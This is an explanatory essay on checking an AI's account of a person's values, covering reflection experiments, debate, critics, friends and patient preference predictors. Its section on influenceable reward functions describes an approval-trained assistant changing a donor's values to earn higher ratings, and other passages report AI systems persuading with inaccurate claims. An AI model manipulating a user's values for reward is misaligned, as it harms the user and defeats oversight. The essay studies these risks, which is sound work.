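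Carlsmith finds problems with three obvious ways to choose the right procedure. We could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, but its details would depend on value judgments, such as how much weight to give consistency or vivid imagination. We could use the procedure Ana prefers, but she may have no settled preference, or may prefer one she would regret. Or we could use the procedure an idealised Ana would choose, but this test is circular. It's also too easy to satisfy, because a procedure that turned her into a fanatic could leave her very pleased with it.

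Sobel had raised a related problem in 1994. An idealised Ana at thirty and one at seventy might give conflicting advice. The essay by crazy88 suggests simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One commenter on the essay says the number of versions should be limited only by what the available hardware can model. But somebody still has to choose which versions take part and set the voting rules.

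Carlsmith also considers the best reply to this argument, which is that most reasonable ways of reflecting may lead to roughly the same place. Where they don't, they may still agree on a lot. It would be strange if any of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves wanted to spend their lives eating bricks, so an AI that predicted this would be wrong even if those selves disagreed about other things. Similarly, different kinds of reflection might leave Ana undecided between the clinic and the local fund, but all of them might turn her against a charity that steals its donors' money.

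Whether reflection converges is partly an empirical question, at least for the kinds of reflection that real people can do.

### Making the claim testable

"You would agree if you thought about it" doesn't rule anything out. If Ana thinks for a month and still disagrees, the assistant can say that she needed two months, or a better book. It has to name the conditions and the change it expects before she starts. It might write this:

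"Ana would now give 40 of her 50 euros a month to the local fund and 10 to the clinic. If she reads an independent report on what each achieves, hears the best case for each, and waits two weeks, she will give the local fund 30 euros or less."

The assistant gives this prediction to someone who keeps it sealed until Ana has decided. Someone other than the assistant also chooses the reports and arguments she reads, because the assistant could choose ones that would make its prediction come true. People who favour each cause should check that the arguments represent it fairly.

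The two-week delay matters because an argument that seems very persuasive at first can soon lose its effect. If Ana gives the local fund 25 euros on the day she reads the material but 39 euros two weeks later, she was impressed and then returned to her earlier view. The tester should record both answers. The later one isn't necessarily more authentic, since she may have forgotten the report.

The prediction also has to be specific to Ana. Suppose it would come true for 70% of people whose values the assistant had described correctly and 40% of people whose values it had got wrong, because most people give more to a clinic after reading good things about it. If it comes true, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, which raises a 50% probability that the assistant is right about Ana's values to about 64%. If nearly everybody gave more to the clinic, a correct prediction that Ana wouldn't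 do so would be much stronger evidence.

None of this shows whether a different route would have taken her somewhere else. For that, the tester needs random assignment. Suppose 400 donors start with the same split as Ana, and the tester assigns 100 at random to each of four routes. These invented figures show what the donors on each route might give the local fund after two weeks, on average:

| Route | If reflection converges | If reflection diverges |
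|---|---|---|
| Case for neighbours first, then case for strangers | €26 | €38 |
| Case for strangers first, then case for neighbours | €25 | €18 |
| Reports only, with no arguments | €27 | €31 |
| Two weeks with no material | €39 | €39 |

If individual answers within each group have a standard deviation of 10 euros, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ €2.80

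In the middle column, the three groups that read something end within 2 euros of one another, a difference that could easily be chance. All three are at least 12 euros below the group that only waited. Here it makes sense to say that informed donors tend to want a more even split, at least when they are informed in one of these ways.

In the right-hand column, the donors who heard the same two arguments in opposite orders end 20 euros apart. The average across the three reading groups, 29 euros, mostly reflects how many donors the tester happened to put on each route, so it is weak evidence of what informed donors want. An assistant that told Ana "you would give the local fund 18 euros if you thought about it" would have to add that this depends on her hearing the case for strangers first.

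Group averages can also hide divergence. Suppose half the donors follow whichever argument they hear first and the other half follow whichever they hear last. With either order, half might give 35 euros and half 15, for an average of 25. A group that heard one order would look the same as a group that heard the other, although each donor would have given 20 euros more or less with the other order. The spread of answers might reveal this, since the answers would form two clusters.

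Ana can hear the arguments for the first time only once, so she can't help directly with this problem. The tester could instead ask her about twelve separate questions, such as whether to move house or lend money to a cousin, and toss a coin each time to decide which side she hears first. If she moves towards the first side on ten or more of the twelve, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, the assistant should be very careful about saying what she would think on reflection, because it may depend on which side she hears first.

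### Experiments that come close

I don't know of any study that has run this whole test on an AI's account of one person's values, but three lines of research cover parts of it.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) studied reflection guided by an AI. In the main experiment, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples among orchards belonging to other agents. A system built on GPT-3.5 showed each person a few examples and asked for their reasons. It then suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider. Afterwards, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new examples.

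It was right 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A comparison version, which had people's explanations of examples but no reflective dialogue, scored 59%. In a second experiment, nine people decided whom a driverless car should save, and the scores were 65% and 53%. People differed in how they judged respect. The 21 participants in the apple experiment used twelve features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

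This suggests that a conversation of about 15 minutes can help an AI predict someone's judgments, but it doesn't show that reflection was the best use of that time. In the driving experiment, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers scored 79%, though the conversational system had used only six examples.

The larger problem is that people judged the test examples after the conversation. Blair and colleagues found in interviews that the system's suggestions had helped shape participants' definitions of respect, and they name five who reconsidered their ideas after seeing alternatives. If the system suggests that respect depends on collecting garbage before apples, and a participant adopts this idea, the transcript will predict her later answers very well. The nine-point gain could come from the system learning what people already valued, influencing them, or both. Collecting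 judgments before the conversation as well would have helped separate these explanations.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans which changes of values are improvements. A chatbot first interviewed them about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion, and summarised what each person cared about on a card. Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from the value on one card to the value on another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one value to another means that participants considered the second wiser in a given situation.

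About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. That is a good result for a method of consulting the public, but people also give this kind of approval to generic descriptions. Each arrow from one value to another records what participants thought of someone else's imagined change between them, in a story written by a language model. No one checked whether people who held the first value later moved to the second. A follow-up could test this by using the arrows to predict how new participants' values would change after they heard the case for each value.

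Deliberative polling measures changes in people's opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin designed it to find out what the public would think with better information and a real chance to discuss an issue. Organisers poll a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Organisers then poll the same people again. In 2019, America in One Room did this with 523 American voters over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live and work in the country fell from 79% to 40%. A control group that didn't attend changed much less.

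These are large changes, and the control group makes it likely that the event caused them. But the results describe groups and don't predict how an individual would change. Everyone also received the same briefing, and different organisers might have chosen materials that led people to different views. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined the small discussion groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong general tendency for members to become more alike or more extreme. So who else is in a person's group may matter less than one might fear, at least with balanced materials and trained moderators.

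### An assistant that changes what it predicts

A human moderator usually has no reward that depends on which views people end up with. Ana's assistant may have one, especially if its developer trained it on user approval. It can then earn that reward either by learning her values or by changing them into values that are easier to satisfy.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues make the reward for taking action a in state s depend on the person's current values, θ. They write this reward function as R_θ(s, a) and let the AI's actions change θ. It is then unclear what the AI should maximise, because its actions can be judged by more than one reward function.

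Suppose Ana cares about visible results, and every month she rates how well her assistant has used her money. Good clinics are hard to find, so she usually gives it a 6 out of 10. The assistant could instead send the money to the local fund and spend the first month persuading her that loyalty is what matters. She gives it a 3 that month, then a 9 in each of the next eleven. Over a year, the totals are:

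| Whose values count | It finds clinics for her | It changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's in each month | 72 | 102 |
| Ana's at the start | 72 | 36 |
| Ana's at the end | 72 | 108 |

A system trained to maximise her monthly ratings would change her mind. It wouldn't need to intend to manipulate her, because training favours whatever leads to higher ratings. If the assistant then predicted that she would value loyalty on reflection, the prediction would come true, and she would agree that it had been right.

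Judging by her original values prevents this, but it also discounts any change in her values that comes from learning. If she had cared about results only because of a misleading article, the assistant would have to treat her later, better-informed view as an error. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for. Each one either encourages the AI to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or makes it too cautious to be much use.

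They also find that planning over a shorter period can help somewhat. An assistant that optimized only this month's rating would choose the 6 over the 3 and leave Ana's values alone. But short-sighted systems can still influence people by accident, and an assistant that never planned beyond this month would manage her savings badly.

The simplest way to protect a test of reflection is to separate the jobs. The assistant makes the prediction, people with no stake in the result choose the material, and Ana reflects without the assistant until she has given her second answer. The assistant's training also shouldn't reward it when she changes her mind. These steps can't undo the effects of earlier conversations. If the assistant has spent a year praising loyalty, even a well-run test will measure values the assistant has already influenced. The tester could compare Ana with similar donors who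 have never used the assistant.

### Learning or manipulation?

Some influence on people's values is welcome. Friends, books and arguments have all influenced Ana, and she would probably be worse off without them. A tester who sees her change her mind therefore needs a way to judge whether the change was legitimate. There are several proposals, and each one fails in some cases:

| Proposed mark of a legitimate change | A case it gets wrong |
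|---|---|
| Ana endorses the change afterwards | Successful brainwashing would also leave her pleased with it |
| Ana approved of the process beforehand | She agreed to it without realising what it would do |
| The same process couldn't have persuaded her of the opposite | She loves her home town, but would have loved another if she had grown up there |
| She can give a reason for the change | She may have made up the reason afterwards |
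| Other people think she has become wiser | They may share the prejudice she has just acquired |

Endorsement afterwards seems the weakest of these because, as Carlsmith argues, nearly any process that changes people's values can also make them approve of the process. Approval beforehand is better, particularly if Ana can stop at any point and agrees to each step separately. She then never has to trust a version of herself very different from the one giving permission.

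The third mark has the advantage that an experiment can check it. *On the limits of idealized values* treats it as a reason for suspicion, not a complete criterion. A tester could randomly assign donors to hear the assistant argue for either the clinic or the local fund, with equal skill and only true statements. If the assistant moves people 9 euros towards the clinic when it argues for the clinic, and 8 euros towards the local fund when it argues for the fund, its persuasiveness explains most of the change. If the figures are 9 and 1, the facts about the clinic probably matter more. Even then, arguments for the clinic might suit the assistant's style better.

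A reason counts for more when somebody else can check it. If Ana says she moved her money because the clinic treats forty patients for what the local fund spends on four, an auditor can check the figures. If they're wrong, the tester can tell her and see whether she changes back. If her view doesn't change at all, the figures probably weren't what persuaded her.

I would trust a change most if Ana had agreed to the process, if people arguing the other way couldn't have moved her just as far, and if she revised her new view when corrected. She could still later regret a change that passed all these tests.

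### Claims beyond any available test

These methods work for information people can absorb and for periods they can wait. The philosophical theories often go much further. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. It tells him that the best possible world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines in patterns he can't understand, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. No experiment would show whether this being has understood something important or has lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

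Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can observe what humanity would want after growing up together for longer and thinking faster. Researchers can test whether small amounts of reflection bring people's views closer together, and then extrapolate. Suppose a group of donors changed its average donation by 10 euros after the first week of reflection, 4 after the second and 1 after the third. Researchers could reasonably expect little change in the fourth week, but a large change could still come later if somebody gave the donors Carlsmith's novel or showed them an argument nobody has thought of yet.

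An AI might claim to solve this problem by simulating Ana for a thousand years of thought. We could check the simulation against the real Ana after a week, and perhaps after a year. Beyond that, nobody could tell whether it still matched her thinking or had drifted toward the habits of the model running it. Current simulations of people already do much worse on unfamiliar questions, and a thousand years of reflection would be extremely unfamiliar.

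Even a reliable answer about what Ana would endorse on reflection might not settle what she should do. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. Not every philosopher would agree, but this seems right for Ana's case. If her assistant says that a far wiser Ana would send the money to the clinic, she can ask what that Ana knows that she doesn't. If the answer is a fact about the clinic, she can check it this week. If the assistant can't explain it in terms she understands, it has given her no good reason to let it move the money.

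## Can critics, friends or rival AI systems help with the check?

Ana could get help checking her assistant's account by asking her sister, having a second AI criticise it, or seeing whether another company's assistant reaches the same conclusion. She has good reason to do so, because recent experiments show that AI systems are very good at changing people's minds.

### How persuasive are these systems?

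*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

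| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21 pence.

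The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories and found something similar. The systems could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the ones promoting a conspiracy as more informative.

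Persuasion was much weaker when the AI hid it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

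These experiments measured political opinions and small donations, so they don't show how easily an AI could mislead Ana about her own values. Her memories of her own life might protect her in a way that they wouldn't on a topic like welfare policy. But she can't look up the answer, and she may be more likely to believe the AI's account if she likes it.

The 1-point result isn't very reassuring in Ana's case. The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because it had few openings. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. An assistant that manages Ana's money has an opening whenever she donates. If it presents an account of her values and defends it, the conversation is also closer to open persuasion. But the AI in the open conversations had instructions to persuade, which her assistant may not have. The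 effects also faded, at least for opinions. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, though Ana's assistant could repeat its account every week.

A particular worry is that long lists of facts seem to be what persuades people. The assistant could support the loyalty explanation by listing 120 real monthly transfers, even though they fit a wish to see results just as well.

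### Making two AI systems argue

One remedy is to have a second AI argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Irving and his colleagues hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a system trained to win does best by telling the truth as persuasively as it can. In Ana's case, one system would argue that she gives out of loyalty and the other that she gives to see results.

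Experiments on questions of fact moderately support debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing a single copy argue for one answer didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

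In another experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences that an AI had written, using different kinds of AI help. On the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least sure, people were right 69.3% of the time without help. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference. Showing them only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The quotations stopped helping once people had more practice.

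The mixed results may depend on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, so they could expose a false claim about the text by quoting it. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two AI systems may recall Ana's bank statements better than she does, but they probably don't have better information about her motives.

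### When the question is about values

Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell warned in 2019 that some human problems with methods like debate might appear only when people discuss value-laden questions (quoted in the LessWrong post *link openai on why we need social scientists*). The experiments above don't test this, because the researchers needed a correct answer to score the judges against.

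A debate about Ana's values would have no such answer. Both sides could quote her emails and donations, but a quotation that fits both accounts can't refute either. Her reaction is also part of the dispute. If the second system describes a child the clinic treated and she is moved, she may have noticed something she already cared about, or the description may have moved her as it would move almost anyone. Her values may also change while she is judging them, whereas the history of aviation doesn't change when a judge finds an argument about supersonic aircraft convincing.

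It would be better for the two systems to end with predictions instead of a verdict. Each would name a choice Ana hasn't made yet and give a sealed prediction of what she will do if its account is right. They would then compete to find questions that clearly distinguish their accounts, which depends less on eloquence.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that even a very good AI would still need Ana, because human values are a subject on which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. Charlie Steiner replied that this works for easy cases but not for hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer when asked to think about it, which couldn't happen if they were always accurate about their values.

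Bridgers conceded that "accurate" was misleading and restated the claim to say that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get. Steiner agreed with this version, but not with her plan to improve people's answers through deliberation and AI assistance. He thinks an AI should look for an idea of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency. He also pointed out that if an AI can accurately predict what a committee would say, the committee doesn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate.

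Her question seems decisive for Ana's assistant as it is now. If its model of Ana's values wrongly includes loyalty to her street, its simulation of her will probably approve of the loyalty account too, because the simulation relies on the same model. Only the real Ana can give an answer that the model doesn't predict. Her answer could still be wrong, so Steiner's objection still applies to a tester who simply asks her and writes down what she says.

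### A critic with one job

An AI critic could avoid some of the problems of debate if its only task were to look for one choice or memory that the assistant's account of the person's values can't explain. It wouldn't propose its own account or say whether the assistant was right.

The critic could ask Ana questions as well as search her records. Asking "Have you ever nearly given money to something far away?" would remind her of the clinic abroad. This memory doesn't fit the loyalty account very well, and she can judge for herself whether it happened. The critic should describe the exception in only a sentence or two, since a long explanation could again persuade her by its length.

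Anyone who searches ten years of someone's life will find something odd, so the tester should also have the critic search just as hard for exceptions to rival accounts. Three exceptions to the loyalty account mean little if the critic also finds three to the results account, but they count heavily against the loyalty account if the critic finds none to the results account.

How much it means when the critic finds nothing depends on how good the critic is. Suppose it finds an exception to 80% of wrong accounts and 30% of right ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

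0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5

which would raise the probability of the loyalty account from 50% to 78%. If the critic found exceptions to only 35% of wrong accounts, the ratio would be 0.7 / 0.65, or about 1.08, and finding nothing would mean almost nothing. The tester can partly measure this by giving the critic Ana's records with accounts written for other people. Those accounts will usually be easier to refute than a subtle mistake about Ana, so the result will probably flatter the critic.

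This kind of critic is a proposal, and studies of AI assistance give some reason for caution. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Without assistance, groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. The suggestions often included the right answer, but people didn't choose it. On a test of emotional intelligence, people couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 16% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

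The same thing could happen when Ana chooses among three accounts written by one language model, because the model may write the account it is biased towards more convincingly, even if nobody intends this. So she should list her own exceptions to the loyalty account before she sees what the critic found.

### A second opinion from another AI

Suppose Ana gives her records to an assistant from another company, and it also concludes that she is loyal to her community. How much this adds depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Say each of them picks the right one of two accounts with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of φ. Then

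P(both right) = p² + φ · p(1 − p)

P(both wrong) = (1 − p)² + φ · p(1 − p)

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Those figures come from other tasks, but they can illustrate the problem. If each source is right 70% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Probability that an answer they agree on is right |
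|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.41 (a person and an AI) | 58% | 18% | 77% |
| 0.60 (two AI systems) | 62% | 22% | 74% |

A fully independent second opinion would raise Ana's confidence from 70% to 84%, but another AI like these would raise it only to 74%. Systems from different companies are trained on much of the same human writing, so they may have learned the same ideas about why people give to food banks.

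Agreement between AI systems can make an account of someone's values less likely to be right. The models in *Deep Value Benchmark* followed the user's value only 30% of the time on average when a surface feature explained the choices equally well. If the value was the real reason for the choices, two such models with independent errors would both be right 9% of the time and both wrong 49% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right only about 16% of the time.

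Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss debates and found no significant gain from using seven judges instead of three. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in panels made up of copies of one model. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven made up of different models with different personas. Another weakness of AI judges is that some will defend a choice they never made.

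Two systems are more informative if they work from different evidence. One could read only Ana's bank statements, while the other reads only her messages about work and friendships, with every mention of charity removed. If both concluded that loyalty matters to her, coincidence in her donations would be a less likely explanation. When the systems disagree, the tester can ask Ana about the disagreement.

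### What friends know

Friends learned about Ana differently than any AI did. They have seen her turn down invitations, complain about charities and decide whom to help move house, most of which never reached her email. They may also notice things that she doesn't.

For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personality, and had friends and strangers rate them too. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests. They were the best judges of their own neuroticism, which includes anxiety, but their friends were better judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, about equally well. Vazire's explanation is that people know more about their own inner lives, but lose this advantage on traits they badly want to have or not to have.

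Ana's possible motives fall on both sides of this division. They are part of her inner life, which should favour her own judgment, but she would much rather be motivated by loyalty than by wanting her neighbours to see her give. Her sister may find it easier to say that Ana always mentions the food bank at street parties. Vazire's study measured traits, not motives, so it supports asking friends but doesn't show that they would be right.

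Friends make mistakes of their own. They like Ana, which may bias everything they say about her, as seems to have happened in the 1934 ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy. They may only be repeating the explanation she gave them years ago. Relatives also have a mixed record of guessing what patients would want.

The tester can reduce these problems by asking several friends separately, before any of them sees the AI's account. Discussion might not add much. When Carro and colleagues let groups talk after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. Combining separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The friends should know Ana from different places, since three people from her street would have seen much the same side of her.

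The tester could ask each of Ana's friends to describe one occasion when she had to choose between helping someone close to her and doing something whose results she could see. This is more useful than asking whether Ana is loyal, because almost any friend would say yes to that. The friends could also predict her answers to the separating questions, and the tester could compare their accuracy with that of a stranger who knows only her age and job.

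Critics, friends and rival AI systems should give their answers to the tester, not to Ana. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If Ana's sister told her that Ana gives to be noticed, Ana might accept it for the same poor reasons people accept an AI's account.

### Evidence or another argument?

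A helper adds evidence by bringing something that the assistant's account didn't already use and that would be less likely if the account were wrong. By that test, the same helper can be useful or nearly useless:

| Helper | Adds evidence | Adds only argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI debater | Predicts a choice that Ana then makes | Gives a more moving explanation of her past donations |
| AI critic | Finds an event that the account can't explain | Says that the account is too simple |
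| Second AI | Reaches the same conclusion from different records | Reads the same bank statements and agrees |
| Friend | Describes something she saw before hearing the account | Reads the account and says it sounds like Ana |

If Ana has time for only one of these before her assistant redirects fifty euros a month, she should probably have someone phone her sister. The caller could ask the sister what Ana would do with the money if the food bank closed, and why she thinks so. The sister may be wrong, but she has known Ana for decades and hasn't heard the assistant's explanation.

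## How is the claim checked for patients who cannot speak?

Ana can still overrule her assistant. If it donates her fifty euros to the wrong cause, she will see the payment and complain. Now suppose she has a severe stroke and can't communicate. Her doctors must decide whether to keep feeding her through a tube. If an AI gives them a wrong account of her values, she can't object.

In American intensive care units, at least 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

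Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient said beforehand which treatments she would want. Most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the patient's actual situation. Without a directive that applies, many countries rely on substituted judgment, in which a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about her wishes, the decision is based on her best interests.

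*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. An AI's model of the patient's values could help answer the question, but it can't establish the moral claim.

### How often relatives are right

The usual figure for how accurately relatives predict a patient's treatment choices is 68%. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described imagined illnesses to people who could still answer, asked which treatments they would want, and had their surrogates guess the answers. In one of the 151 scenarios, the person has spent months in a coma after a stroke and needs a machine to breathe, and the question is whether doctors should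 try to revive them if their heart stops. None of the studies checked decisions about patients who were actually unconscious.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the discussions may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

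Relatives may also be guessing from their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) found that 153 people in relationships predicted their partners would decide much as they would themselves. Some of these predictions may be accurate, since couples often agree.

The 68% figure is well above a coin toss, but the better comparison is with what a stranger could guess. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers as the review, makes this comparison using a crude rule derived from opinion surveys: patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the prediction depended on whether it described the outlook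 in positive or negative terms.

The rule predicted 78.5% of patients' answers correctly, and surrogates predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. So on average, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a rule that treats everybody alike.

The rule and relatives can make different mistakes even if they are equally accurate on average. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that nobody would, so it is wrong about everyone who would. A daughter who knows that her father's faith forbids giving up might predict his choice correctly, but make mistakes about his other wishes that the rule avoids.

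### Predicting from other people

A Patient Preference Predictor would refine the crude rule. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea dates to 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed it formally in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about imagined treatments and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. When a patient couldn't speak, a statistical model would predict her wishes from those of similar people.

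Critics object that this doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even if the prediction is right. Other people's wishes can be evidence of what Ana wants without being her reasons for wanting it. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares such a prediction with sentencing an offender partly by how often people of the same race reoffend.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. The study used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Always predicting the more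 common answer might have been nearly as accurate, which would make this result less impressive.

### A model of one patient

To answer the objection about individuality, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed adapting a language model to a single patient. The system, called P4, would train further on her medical records, questionnaires, emails and perhaps social media posts. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be.

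The paper describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on population data might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might detect signs in her own writing that she would accept it.

P4 was only a proposal in 2024. The National University of Singapore, where several of its proponents work, is now developing a version that learns from a person's answers to medical scenarios. It tracks how much she cares about comfort, independence, living longer and not being a burden, and how these priorities change with the situation. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size, baseline or comparison with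 relatives, so this figure can't be directly compared with relatives' 68%. Seeing the system's suggestions before answering could also have raised agreement, since people readily accept a fluent suggestion.

Earlier tests of a similar idea used synthetic patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 50 of them, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health, and cost. It then predicted 20 more choices by the same patient and got 70.5% right.

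A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, had GPT-4 predict which donor kidney each of 605 synthetic patients would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the patient's earlier choices, and 80.0% after seeing five. One choice reveals little about a person, so most of the 75.5% probably reflects what nearly everyone wants, such as a kidney that works for longer. The patients' choices came from a statistical model, so the study shows that GPT-4 can partly recover a pattern from such a model. Real patients also misread questions and change their minds.

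A correct model of a patient's values doesn't help if the system giving the advice ignores it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested for this problem in four language models, using two medical cases. In twelve versions of each case, the patient stated a preference, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5, and Basu compared these ratings with the ratings for a version in which the patient stated no preference.

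The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13–27% of the 4-point maximum. (Basu also gives 3–7%, which doesn't fit the paper's index.) DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's values implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in only 62.5% of the cases where there was a clear direction. Having GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering didn't make it more responsive.

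Two cases is a very small sample, and newer models have since replaced these four. A small change isn't always a mistake, because one treatment may be best for almost anyone. But if an AI tells Ana's sister that it has taken Ana's values into account, that shouldn't reassure her. She could learn more by telling it that Ana has the opposite values and seeing whether its advice changes.

### Would a personalised predictor help?

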